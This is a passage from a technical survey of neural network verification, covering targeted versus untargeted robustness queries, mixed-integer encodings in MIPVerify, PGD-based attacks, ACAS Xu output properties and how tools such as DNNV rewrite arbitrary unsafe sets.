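Equivalently, the highest wrong-class score is at least s_c(x), which means the smallest margin is zero or less. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write robustness as the requirement that the smallest margin stay positive. In the running example, the smallest margin is min(1.5 − 2·h1, 1.25 − h2), which equals −0.1 at the violation x = 0.8.

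An untargeted query is satisfiable if some x in X satisfies at least one of the comparisons joined by "or". A targeted query keeps only one of those comparisons, so it is satisfiable if some x in X lets one named class match or beat class c.

### Why both routes give the same verdict

The untargeted query is SAT exactly when at least one of the K − 1 targeted queries is SAT. The proof has two directions:

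- Suppose the untargeted query is SAT. Then some x in X has a wrong class j with s_j(x) ≥ s_c(x). The same x satisfies the targeted query for j, so that query is SAT too.
- Suppose the targeted query for some class j is SAT. Then some x in X has s_j(x) ≥ s_c(x). This makes one part of the "or" true, so x also satisfies the untargeted query.

The untargeted query is therefore UNSAT exactly when all the targeted queries are. This holds for any network and any region, as long as every query uses the same ones. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, present the equivalence as a proposition and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated it before. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, had already used one direction of it when they concluded that a network is robust if every targeted query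 is UNSAT.

Gopinath and colleagues point out that a SAT answer for class j does not mean that the network predicts j. Suppose A is the correct class and the network gives A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 3. The input satisfies the query for B, but the network predicts C, which still violates robustness.

A stricter kind of targeted query requires the target to score at least as high as every other class, which takes K − 1 inequalities instead of one. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind. The strict queries miss no violations, because whenever some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, the highest-scoring wrong class does too and so satisfies its own strict query. Either kind can therefore be used to prove robustness.

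### One query: branching on the class

A solver that already splits on ReLUs can treat the choice of wrong class as one more split. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou does this for a maximum. In the running example, the query requires M ≥ A, where M = max(B, C). Marabou adds two nonnegative variables, equal to M − B and M − C. One case of the split sets M − B to zero, so M equals B and the requirement becomes B ≥ A. The other case sets M − C to zero, so the requirement becomes C ≥ A.

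The solver can choose when to make this split. If it splits on the class first, it effectively runs two targeted queries. If it splits on a ReLU first, anything it deduces about that ReLU applies to both classes.

### One query: encoding the maximum with binary variables

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) introduced MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network and the negated property in a single mixed-integer program. Such a program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

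Take a ReLU with input z and output h, where earlier computations have shown that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. MIPVerify adds a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The constants u and l replace the very large constant in the Gurobi encoding that Katz and colleagues tested. If l is not negative or u is not positive, the ReLU's state is already known, so it needs no binary variable.

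The highest wrong score works in a similar way. Let M be this maximum, let each wrong score s_i lie between l_i and u_i, and let v_i be the largest upper bound among the other wrong classes. Each wrong class gets a binary variable a_i:

- M ≥ s_i for every i
- M ≤ s_i + (1 − a_i)·(v_i − l_i) for every i
- the a_i add up to 1

The last constraint selects exactly one class. For the selected class, the term with (1 − a_i) is zero, so M ≤ s_i and M ≥ s_i give M = s_i. For any other class, the upper limit on M is at least s_i + v_i − l_i, which is never below v_i. M equals the selected class's score, which cannot exceed v_i, so this limit has no effect.

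The final condition in the query compares the correct class's score, s_c, with M. Tjeng and colleagues use s_c < M, which does not count ties as violations, whereas s_c ≤ M does.

For the running example with ε = 1, B lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and C between −0.25 and 0.75. The constraints are

- M ≥ B and M ≥ C
- M ≤ B + 1.25·(1 − a_B)
- M ≤ C + 2.75·(1 − a_C)
- a_B + a_C = 1
- M ≥ A

At x = 0.8, the scores of A, B and C are 1.8, 1.9 and 0.55. Selecting C would require M ≤ 0.55 and M ≥ 1.9, which is impossible. Selecting B gives M = 1.9, which is above A's score of 1.8, so the program finds the violation.

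### Dropping classes that cannot win

MIPVerify can often leave out wrong classes before the search starts. If the upper bound on a class's score is below the lower bound on some other score, that class can't have the highest score. In the running example with ε = 1, A never falls below 1 and C never rises above 0.75, so MIPVerify leaves out C and checks only B ≥ A.

This depends on tight bounds. Interval arithmetic treats each neuron's range separately, so it allows h1 and h2 both to reach 1 and gives C an upper bound of 1.75, which is too high to exclude it. Linear programming includes the constraint that h1 and h2 cannot both be large, and gives 0.75. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use the slower linear programs only where a tighter bound could simplify the encoding.

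They measured how many labels the bounds ruled out on networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified training reduces a provable upper bound on the network's worst-case error, while adversarial training trains the network on examples found by an attack.

| Network | Training | Labels ruled out (mean) | ReLUs still undecided (mean) | Seconds per image (mean) |
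|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | certified | 6.57 | 121 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 3.14 | 546 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional | certified | 6.87 | 312 | 46.33 |
| Two hidden layers | adversarial | 4.77 | 55 | 3.69 |
| One hidden layer | certified | 0.00 | 298 | 312.43 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one takes almost 40 times as long to verify. It has fewer excluded labels and more undecided ReLUs, so the table does not show how much each contributes to the slowdown.

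Bounds must also be specific to the region. When Tjeng and colleagues computed them for all possible images instead, the mean time on the small certified network rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, not counting the hour spent computing the bounds.

MIPVerify can also look for the smallest change that produces any wrong label. In the version Liu and colleagues describe, it then compares the size of that change with the size of the region. In the running example, B reaches A at a distance of 0.75 and C at 1.25, so the smallest change is 0.75 and the network is robust for any smaller ε. On a similar task with one target label at a time, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. The verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on MIPVerify's encoding to check several inputs together.

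### One query per wrong class

Gopinath and colleagues used Reluplex, which accepts only conjunctions, so they ran a separate query for each wrong label.

Separate queries also suit verifiers that compute bounds instead of searching for inputs. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) maximise the target class's score minus the correct class's score. For a fixed target, this difference is linear in the last hidden layer. In the running example, it is 2·h1 − 1.5 for B and h2 − 1.25 for C. If the upper bound on the difference is negative, the target can never win. Otherwise, an incomplete verifier's answer for that target is inconclusive.

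### Combining the verdicts

The equivalence gives a rule for combining the answers to the targeted queries:

- If any query is SAT, the network is not robust.
- If every query is UNSAT, the network is robust.
- Otherwise the result is unknown.

The last case arises when no query is SAT but at least one ran out of time or ended without a definite answer. Such a query must not count as UNSAT, since its target may be the one that wins. The rule looks obvious, but at least one verifier has broken it. In the running example, it gives these verdicts:

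| ε | Smallest margin over B | Query for B | Smallest margin over C | Query for C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | UNSAT | 0.65 | UNSAT | UNSAT: robust |
| 1 | −0.5 | SAT | 0.25 | UNSAT | SAT: not robust |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | SAT | −0.25 | SAT | SAT: not robust |

With ε = 1, if the query for C had timed out, the combined verdict would still be SAT, because one input where B ≥ A is enough to violate robustness. If the query for B had timed out instead, the verdict would be unknown, even though the query for C returned UNSAT.

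### Early stopping and the order of targets

A classifier with ten classes needs nine targeted queries per input, and one with a thousand classes needs 999. At one second per query, those 999 queries take almost 17 minutes for a single image. The verifier can stop at the first SAT answer, but to prove an input robust it must rule out every target, either with a query or with bounds.

It therefore helps to try the most likely wrong label first. Gopinath and colleagues try the wrong labels in descending order of score at the centre of the region, and report that Reluplex usually solves SAT queries faster than UNSAT ones. Wan and colleagues instead compute a range for each label's score over the whole region and start with the label that has the highest upper bound.

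The two orders can differ. At the centre of the running example, x = 0, C scores −0.25 and B scores −0.5, so ordering by central scores puts C first, and the query for C finds no violation. Over the region with ε = 1, B can reach 2.5 and C only 0.75, so ordering by upper bounds puts B first, and the first query finds a violation.

What to do after an inconclusive answer depends on the verifier. Wan and colleagues record it and go on to the next target, since a later query may still be SAT. Maleki and colleagues stop at the first inconclusive answer because their verifiers only compute upper bounds and never return a violation, so the later classes cannot change the result.

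CORE, a procedure by Maleki and colleagues, also shows how current verifiers can benefit from separate targets. For each wrong class, it runs a fast verifier first and a slower one only if the fast one fails. On a fully connected MNIST network, it certified as many images as a slow method based on semidefinite programming, which tracks how pairs of neurons vary together, and reduced the average time by up to 86.30%. A single untargeted query would have required the slow method for all classes if even one of them was difficult.

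### Parallel running, shared work and measured times

Targeted queries are independent, so they can run in parallel, and the first SAT answer makes the rest unnecessary. An untargeted query can also run in parallel, but the solver has to split it first. Wu and colleagues describe a mode in which Marabou splits a query by input ranges or by the states of its ReLUs and gives the parts to idle processors.

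Separate queries repeat work, since each one encodes the same network and may compute the same bounds and split on the same ReLUs. Wan and colleagues suggest this as a reason one of their tools sometimes became slower. Later methods avoid some of this repetition by bounding all margins together.

Wan and colleagues ran existing tools both ways on 100 MNIST images. The table gives total times in seconds, excluding label sorting, which took at most 2.2 seconds. The MIPVerify results are for a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons. The results for Neurify, which uses interval bounds, are for a network with two layers of 100.

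| ε | MIPVerify, all labels together | MIPVerify, per target | Neurify, all labels together | Neurify, per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.20 | 2.18 | 3.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 275.48 | 70.82 | 12.49 | 13.70 |
| 5 | 526.75 | 348.12 | 56.88 | 61.92 |
| 7 | 764.89 | 692.29 | 151.25 | 166.75 |
| 9 | 996.45 | 971.56 | 140.95 | 170.09 |
| 11 | 1,217.51 | 1,210.78 | 115.57 | 128.02 |

The speedup of up to 36 times reported in the abstract matches the top MIPVerify row once sorting is included. At ε = 11 the speedup almost disappears, even though only 19 of the 100 images were still robust and stopping at the first violation should therefore have helped most. This suggests that the gains at small ε came mainly from discarding labels that could not become the network's prediction.

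That makes the comparison hard to interpret, because Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify already discards such labels, while Wan and colleagues assert that the tool treats all wrong labels alike. The experiment does not separate the effect of splitting the query from the effects of discarding and sorting labels.

Splitting can also change the verdict of a tool that stops without an answer after a fixed amount of work, such as Neurify, which limits how many times it refines its bounds. On the smaller network at ε = 7, Neurify proved 44 images robust when it handled all labels together and 49 when it handled them separately.

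### When one target is the whole question

An UNSAT answer for one wrong label proves that the network never assigns that label within a given region. Gopinath and colleagues call this targeted robustness. It is a step in proving full robustness and also a guarantee in its own right. In their example, a self-driving car's network for reading traffic lights should never mistake green for red or red for green, but sometimes reading green as yellow may be tolerable.

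For targeted robustness, the simple and strict targeted queries are no longer interchangeable. Suppose that for a green light, the network scores green 1, red 2 and yellow 3. It predicts yellow, which is tolerable. The simple query requires only that red score at least as high as green, so it returns SAT even though the network does not predict red. This input does not satisfy the strict query, which also requires red to score at least as high as yellow. UNSAT from the simple query proves targeted robustness, but after SAT one has to check which label the network predicts.

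Gopinath and colleagues chose their regions by grouping known inputs with the same label into clusters. On one ACAS Xu network, they examined the 40 densest clusters with a limit of 12 hours each. They proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong advisory. In 9 others, some targeted queries were UNSAT and the rest timed out. Full robustness for those 9 is "unknown" under the combining rule, but each UNSAT answer still rules out one wrong advisory. Reluplex cannot express ordinary straight-line distance, so they measured distance by summing the differences in each input, and the proofs cover only part of each cluster.

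On MNIST they examined ten clusters and found violations for every target label in eight of them. In the other two, which were the densest, they found violations for every target label except the one that scored lowest at the cluster's centre.

Longuet and colleagues studied a case where the weaker guarantee is closer to what the user needs. Their networks detect faults in the wheels that turn a satellite. One network has four classes, which are no type C fault and a type C fault at urgency level 1, 2 or 3. Marabou checked each region with three strict queries, one per wrong class. In one region around a level 1 fault, it found an input that the network classified as level 2. The network is therefore not robust in that region, but it still detects a fault for this input.

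If the aim is only to avoid missing a fault, a region around a faulty example needs only one UNSAT answer, for the class "no fault". Around a normal example, all three queries matter because every wrong class would be a false alarm. When Longuet and colleagues rescaled the signal, changes of more than 2% strongly affected the exact class, but the networks were quite robust when only fault detection counted. The proofs cover ranges estimated from ten altered versions of each signal, so an unusual disturbance could fall outside them.

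Separate queries are useful here because they show which classes are reachable. A single untargeted query may stop after finding a level 2 prediction, without determining whether the network can also miss the fault altogether.

Targeted robustness can also help explain a prediction. The method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) looks for input features that can all change by up to ε without the prediction switching to a chosen class. It requires the lower bound on the original class's score to be above the upper bound on the target's score. An optional check requires the target to outscore every other wrong class, but the paper's evaluation omits this check because it can be too restrictive when several classes have similar scores.

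### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The same choice arises for attack algorithms. Many use projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss, a measure of error. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. It usually repeats the search from several starting points.

One common loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. This corresponds to the untargeted query, because a positive value means that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. A targeted loss uses the score of one chosen wrong class instead of the highest. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, an attack that uses a different target each time it restarts.

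The advantage of MultiTargeted can be seen in an example with three classes whose scores are linear functions of one input. Only one wrong class can outscore the correct class, and only near the left end of the region. The untargeted loss increases towards both ends, because the other wrong class's score gets closer to the correct class's score on the right but never exceeds it. Half of the random starting points therefore lead to the wrong end, and at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted instead uses one attempt for each wrong class. The loss for the class that can outscore the correct one increases towards the left from every starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

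Gowal and colleagues prove that if the network is linear throughout a convex region, one attempt per wrong class is enough to find the worst input. In a million trials with random linear classifiers of three classes, two untargeted attempts found 96.16% of the possible violations. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class could have the highest score.

The guarantee does not extend to networks that are not linear within the region, as the running example with ε = 1 shows. The untargeted loss leads to a violation from any starting point above 0.125, which covers 44% of the region, so at least one of two attempts succeeds 68% of the time. With B as the target, the loss is flat for negative x, so the attack succeeds from only half of the starting points. With C as the target, it succeeds only if it starts above 0.75. At least one of these two targeted attempts succeeds 56% of the time.

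Gowal and colleagues also found mixed results on larger networks. They gave both attacks the same amount of computation and measured how often the network still predicted correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TRADES is a training method designed for robustness.

| Network | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
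| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 88.21% | 88.43% |

Gowal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly near the test images and the MNIST network did not, which fits their theory. On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, they saved time by attacking only the highest-scoring wrong classes, and two targets were enough to outperform the untargeted attack. An attack can skip classes because it isn't meant to prove robustness, but a verifier must first prove that a skipped class cannot get the highest score.

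*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on every network. Switching between two losses within one attack lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points, depending on the pair, compared with single-loss attacks.

Even a strong attack can miss violations that a complete verifier finds. Tjeng and colleagues tested their small certified MNIST network with changes of up to 0.1. PGD made the network fail on 4.11% of test images, while MIPVerify found failures on 4.38% and proved the network robust on all the others. On a version trained for changes of up to 0.4, PGD found failures on 39.22% of images, but the true figure was 48.98%.

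## Arbitrary unsafe sets as unions of polytopes, 2017 to 2021

Robustness compares the correct class's score with every other score, but many requirements have a different form. A steering angle may have to stay within limits, either of two advisories may be acceptable, or a rule may apply only while another output is low. All of these can be written as linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Their negations can too, so putting the negation in disjunctive normal form expresses the unsafe set as a union of polytopes. The number of polytopes depends on the shape of the safe set and on how carefully the result is simplified.

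### The complement of a polytope

Suppose the safe set is a polytope with m faces. If y is the list of outputs, each face i has a list of weights a_i and a limit b_i, and y is safe when all m inequalities hold:

- a_1·y ≤ b_1 and a_2·y ≤ b_2 and … and a_m·y ≤ b_m

One broken inequality puts y outside, so the negation is

- a_1·y > b_1 or a_2·y > b_2 or … or a_m·y > b_m

The complement of a polytope with m faces is therefore a union of m half-spaces. The robot arm's safe range has two faces, a lower and an upper limit, so its complement is two half-lines. The half-spaces usually overlap. For example, a point diagonally beyond the corner of a square lies outside two of its sides. The overlap does not matter, because one broken inequality is enough for a violation.

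Liu and colleagues restrict the output sets in their survey to polytopes and complements of polytopes. When the safe set is a single polytope, the "or" adds only modest work because a verifier can check one face at a time. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, do this within each part of the input region where the network is linear. For each face, they solve a linear program to find how far the output can go beyond it. A positive result is a violation; otherwise, they check the next face. (They use "SAT" for a property that holds, the opposite of the usual convention.) For networks with one hidden layer, their bound on the running time is proportional to the number of output faces and grows polynomially with the number of neurons but exponentially with the number of inputs.

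Splitting the property before negating it also works here, because "every input satisfies P and Q" means the same as "every input satisfies P, and every input satisfies Q". *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) does this for networks that predict the position of a key in an index. Each prediction must lie within 100 or 150 places of the true position, depending on the specification, so each property splits into two, one for the upper limit and one for the lower. A safe set defined with an "or", such as the one in property 3 of ACAS Xu, does not split this way.

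### Safe sets made of several polytopes

Now suppose an output is safe if it lies in any one of k polytopes. It is unsafe only if it lies outside all of them, so it must break at least one inequality of each:

- (break a face of the first polytope) and (break a face of the second) and … and (break a face of the k-th)

Each bracket contains an "or" of m inequalities. Expanding the formula means choosing one inequality from each bracket, and there are m^k ways to do that. Each choice is a conjunction of k inequalities.

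Take a single output y that is safe between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Here m = 2 and k = 2, so there are four conjunctions:

- y < 0 and y < 2, which simplifies to y < 0
- y < 0 and y > 3, which is impossible
- y > 1 and y < 2, which is the gap between the two intervals
- y > 1 and y > 3, which simplifies to y > 3

Three alternatives remain. In larger cases, the difference between the mechanical expansion and the simplified form can be enormous.

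The growth comes from negating an "or" of "ands". If an engineer describes the unsafe set directly as a union of k polytopes, the query has k alternatives, no matter how many faces each polytope has.

### Property 8: sixteen pairs and three alternatives

Property 8 of ACAS Xu accepts either of two advisories. The appendix of *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the output requirement as "weak left" (WL) is minimal or clear-of-conflict (COC) is minimal. The safe set is therefore a union of two polytopes with four faces each, and its negation is

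- (WL < COC or WR < COC or SL < COC or SR < COC) and (COC < WL or WR < WL or SL < WL or SR < WL)

The expansion has 4² = 16 pairs. In the table below, each row is a way to beat COC and each column is a way to beat WL. "Beat" means "score lower than" because the lowest score wins.

| | COC < WL | WR < WL | SL < WL | SR < WL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WL < COC | impossible | WR beats both | SL beats both | SR beats both |
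| WR < COC | WR beats both | WR beats both | WR or SL beats both | WR or SR beats both |
| SL < COC | SL beats both | WR or SL beats both | SL beats both | SL or SR beats both |
| SR < COC | SR beats both | WR or SR beats both | SL or SR beats both | SR beats both |

The entries follow from four short arguments:

- WL < COC and COC < WL contradict each other.
- The other pairs in the top row and the left column form chains. For example, WR < WL and WL < COC together give WR < COC, so WR beats both.
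- On the rest of the diagonal, one advisory beats both COC and WL directly.
- The remaining six pairs name two different advisories, such as WR < COC and SL < WL. Whichever of WR and SL is lower beats both COC and WL.

Every possible pair therefore implies at least one of these alternatives:

- WR < COC and WR < WL
- SL < COC and SL < WL
- SR < COC and SR < WL

All three are among the sixteen pairs, so the simplification leaves the unsafe set unchanged. A solver that accepts only conjunctions needs three queries instead of sixteen.

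A program might not find this simplification. An obvious rule, deleting impossible pairs and any pair that lies entirely inside another, removes the contradiction and the six chains but leaves nine pairs. One of them, "WR < COC and SL < WL", lies inside the union of two alternatives but not inside either one, so a program that compares pairs two at a time will keep it.

The simplification should also come before any step that replaces < with ≤. Otherwise the contradictory pair becomes "WL ≤ COC and COC ≤ WL", and a solver can satisfy it with any input where the two permitted advisories tie.

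*SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing networks that violate their specifications, has a compact way of writing such conditions. It expresses property 7, which forbids both strong turns, as a comparison of two minima: the lower of SL and SR must exceed the lowest of the other three scores. Written in the same style, the violation of property 8 is

- min(WR, SL, SR) < min(COC, WL)

This form makes the three alternatives easy to see, because the minimum on the left has three candidates and each alternative requires one of them to be lower than both scores on the right. It also shortens property 7, whose two unsafe polytopes need three inequalities each instead of four, since the comparison between SL and SR is unnecessary.

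The same reasoning works for any number of classes. If t of a network's K classes are acceptable winners, the mechanical expansion has (K − 1)^t conjunctions, but K − t are enough. With ten classes and three acceptable winners, 7 conjunctions are enough instead of 729.

### Keeping the correct class in the top k

When many classes are similar, it can be reasonable to require only that the correct class stay among the k highest-scoring ones. This holds if fewer than k wrong classes score at least as high as the correct one. The negation is that at least k wrong classes do.

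Suppose there are four classes, A is correct and k = 2. A violation needs two classes that reach A's score, which can happen in three ways:

- B ≥ A and C ≥ A
- B ≥ A and D ≥ A
- C ≥ A and D ≥ A

In general, there is one alternative for every set of k wrong classes, so there are (K − 1)! / (k! · (K − 1 − k)!) alternatives.

| k | Alternatives with 10 classes | Alternatives with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
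| 1 | 9 | 999 |
| 2 | 36 | 498,501 |
| 3 | 84 | 165,668,499 |
| 5 | 126 | about 8.2 trillion |

Unlike the pairs in property 8, none of these alternatives is redundant based on the output condition alone. For any set of k wrong classes, there is a list of scores in which exactly those classes score at least as high as the correct class, and that list satisfies only one alternative, though a particular network may never produce such scores.

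The number falls again when k is close to K. With k = K − 1, the correct class must not come last, so the property is violated only when every other class scores at least as high. Property 2 of ACAS Xu has this form, with the order of the scores reversed. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective* writes it as an "or" of the comparisons "COC's score is at most score i", where i runs from 1 to 5. But i should start at 2, because COC is itself score 1 and "COC ≤ COC" is always true. With that comparison included, the property would hold for every network and its negation would be UNSAT, although Katz and colleagues found violations on 35 networks.

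The next table compares the mechanical expansion with the simplified form. In the last row, two networks with ten classes each must always predict the same class. The safe set has ten polytopes, one for each class on which they can agree, and each polytope has 9 + 9 faces. A violation means the networks pick different classes, which can happen in 10 × 9 ways.

| Requirement | Polytopes in the safe set | Faces of each | Mechanical expansion | Simplified |
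|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class out of ten must win | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| COC or WL must win (property 8) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Correct class in the top 5 of 10 | 126 | 5 | 5^126, about 10^88 | 126 |
| Two ten-class networks agree | 10 | 18 | 18^10, about 3.6 trillion | 90 |

An encoding can also avoid listing the alternatives. In a mixed-integer program like the one MIPVerify uses, each wrong class j can have a variable z_j that is 0 or 1. Setting z_j = 1 forces class j's score to be at least the correct class's score, and another constraint requires the z_j to sum to at least k. With 1,000 classes this takes 999 variables, though the solver must still search their combinations.

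### Moving the property into the network

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, avoid the expansion by appending the property to the network as extra layers. The extended network has a single output, and the property holds if that output stays positive throughout the input region. Three rules build the layers:

- For a single inequality c·y ≥ b, a linear layer with weights c and bias −b computes c·y − b. The result shows by how much the inequality holds, and it is negative if the inequality fails.
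- For an "or" of inequalities, a max-pooling unit outputs the largest of these results. One positive result is enough to make it positive.
- For an "and", the layers need the smallest result. They compute it by flipping all the signs, taking the maximum and flipping the sign of that, because min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q).

Nested formulas need several such layers in a row. The query then always has the same form and asks whether the final output can be zero or less. (The 2017 paper writes its properties with ≥, so an output of exactly zero satisfies the property and the query at once. The 2020 version by Bunel and colleagues uses > and removes the overlap.)

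In the running example, robustness is an "and", so the added layers are:

1. A linear layer that computes B − A and C − A.
2. A max-pooling unit that outputs the larger of the two.
3. A linear layer that flips the sign.

The final output is the smaller of the two margins. The weaker requirement that A must not come last is an "or", so a linear layer computes the margins A − B and A − C, and a max-pooling unit outputs the larger one.

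| x | A − B | A − C | Output for "A comes first" | Output for "A is not last" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.25 | −0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

The lowest output for "A comes first" is 0.3 on |x| ≤ 0.6 and −0.5 on |x| ≤ 1, the same as the smallest margins found earlier. The output for "A is not last" is at least 1.25 for every real x.

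max(p, q) equals p + max(0, q − p), so a solver that accepts only ReLUs can handle it. With p = B − A and q = C − A, the new ReLU receives C − B. At x = 0.8, p is 0.1 and C − B is −1.35, so the ReLU gives 0, the maximum is 0.1 and the final output is −0.1. If the solver splits on this ReLU, which encodes the choice between the two wrong classes, one case covers the inputs where C scores at least as high as B, and the other covers the rest.

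The added layers grow with the number of inequalities in the property, not the number of ways to combine them. A safe set of k polytopes with m faces each needs k·m linear results, k minima and one maximum. Property 8 needs eight differences, two minima and one maximum, and doesn't have to be expanded into sixteen pairs.

The saving is largest for top-k conditions, where the final output is the correct class's score minus the k-th highest wrong-class score. To find the fifth highest of 999 scores, the layers can compare neighbouring scores and pass the larger one along, as in a bubble sort. The first pass takes 998 comparisons, and five passes take 4,980. Each comparison needs one ReLU, plus some neurons to carry the other scores forward. Disjunctive normal form would need 8.2 trillion alternatives for the same condition.

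Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that their form does not make a problem easier to solve, since the added units introduce their own case distinctions. The advantage they see is that a single procedure can handle a property with several "or" clauses. They state that earlier work had to split such properties into separate queries, citing the Reluplex paper, which is some evidence on a point that Katz and colleagues left open. Shriver and colleagues add that the original ACAS Xu benchmark came with a custom version of Reluplex for each property.

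A single output also turns verification into a minimisation problem, which Bunel and colleagues solve by branch and bound. The algorithm repeatedly splits the problem into parts and computes a lower bound on the output in each. It discards a part if the bound is positive, and it stops with a violation if it finds an input whose output is negative. If the exact minimum is positive, it gives the margin by which the property holds, but a proof doesn't require computing it. In tests on networks trained on a modified version of MNIST, properties that held or failed by a large margin were easy to decide, and those with small margins took much longer.

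Bunel and colleagues compared several methods on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Reluplex decided 79.26% of them within two hours each. The best version of branch and bound decided 98.40% within one hour each, and it matched Reluplex's success rate in roughly a hundredth of the time. They attribute the gain to tighter bounds, recomputed after every split, and to a better choice of which input to split. The experiment shows that the single-output form is compatible with a fast solver, but it does not compare that form with separate queries on the same solver.

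### One suffix network per alternative

DNNV, a framework by Shriver and colleagues, runs 13 verifiers, some of which accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only robustness properties. The DNNV paper gives the example of a clothing classifier that, when it labels an image as a coat, must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker". MIPVerify cannot express this requirement. Neurify can, but the user would have to write new code and recompile the verifier.

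DNNV negates the property, converts it to disjunctive normal form and builds a separate network for each disjunct. The new network consists of the original one followed by a small suffix that classifies each output as a violation or not. DNNV's *Property Reduction*, a documentation page, works through the steps for DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. DroNet receives a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and predicts a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to collide. The property covers every possible image:

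- if P ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ S ≤ 5°

Here the "if" part contains a condition on an output. A violation has to meet the "if" part and break the "then" part, so the condition on P stays as it is and only the limits on S change:

- P ≤ 0.1 and (S < −5° or S > 5°)

Disjunctive normal form has two disjuncts:

- P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5°
- P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5°

DNNV then writes each disjunct as a matrix inequality A·y ≤ b, with one row per inequality and one column per output. It moves variables to the left and constants to the right, reverses any inequality that points the wrong way, and replaces < by ≤ with a slightly smaller constant. Ignoring that tiny change, the matrices are:

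| Disjunct | Row for S | Limit | Row for P | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too far in the negative direction | (1, 0) | −5 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| Too far in the positive direction | (−1, 0) | −5 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The suffix has two layers. The first uses A as its weights and −b as its biases, followed by ReLUs, so it computes max(0, A·y − b). Each neuron outputs zero if its inequality holds and otherwise outputs the amount by which the inequality fails. In the first DroNet suffix, the neurons compute max(0, S + 5) and max(0, P − 0.1). In the second, they compute max(0, 5 − S) and max(0, P − 0.1).

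The last layer has two outputs. Output 0 sums the neurons of the previous layer, and output 1 is always zero. The new property, which is the same for every suffix, requires output 0 to be greater than output 1. This is the robustness property for a two-class classifier where class 0 means "no violation".

| S | P | Output 0, first suffix | Output 0, second suffix | Original property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
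| 3° | 0.04 | 8 | 2 | satisfied |
| −8° | 0.04 | 0 | 13 | violated |
| 9° | 0.04 | 14 | 0 | violated |
| −8° | 0.30 | 0.2 | 13.2 | satisfied |

In the last row, the drone turns sharply but the predicted risk of collision is high, so the property allows the turn. The neuron for P outputs 0.2, which keeps the sum above zero.

Output 0 cannot be negative, so a violation always appears as a tie between the two outputs. A tool that does not count ties as violations would report every reduced property as proved, including false ones.

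The clothing property needs only one suffix. It is violated when "coat" has the highest of the ten scores and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker", which takes ten inequalities and ten neurons. For robustness in the running example, DNNV's method produces one suffix with max(0, A − B) and another with max(0, A − C), corresponding to the two targeted queries.

With the layers of Bunel and colleagues, the DroNet property would need only one network, with the output max(P − 0.1, min(S + 5, 5 − S)). The advantage of the suffixes is that they use only fully connected layers and ReLUs and produce a final property that many tools already accept. But they require one network per disjunct, and the published algorithm includes no step for removing redundant disjuncts. A property that expands mechanically into trillions of conjunctions would therefore be infeasible to check this way, even if 90 of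 them were enough to express it.

Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks and counted how many combinations of verifier and benchmark would run. Of 223 combinations that seemed possible, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. With DNNV, the verifier Planet could run on 16 benchmarks instead of 5, and nnenum on 13 instead of 1. Part of this increase comes from translating file formats and simplifying network structures, so the count does not isolate the effect of rewriting the properties.

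### Why the reduced problems are equivalent to the original

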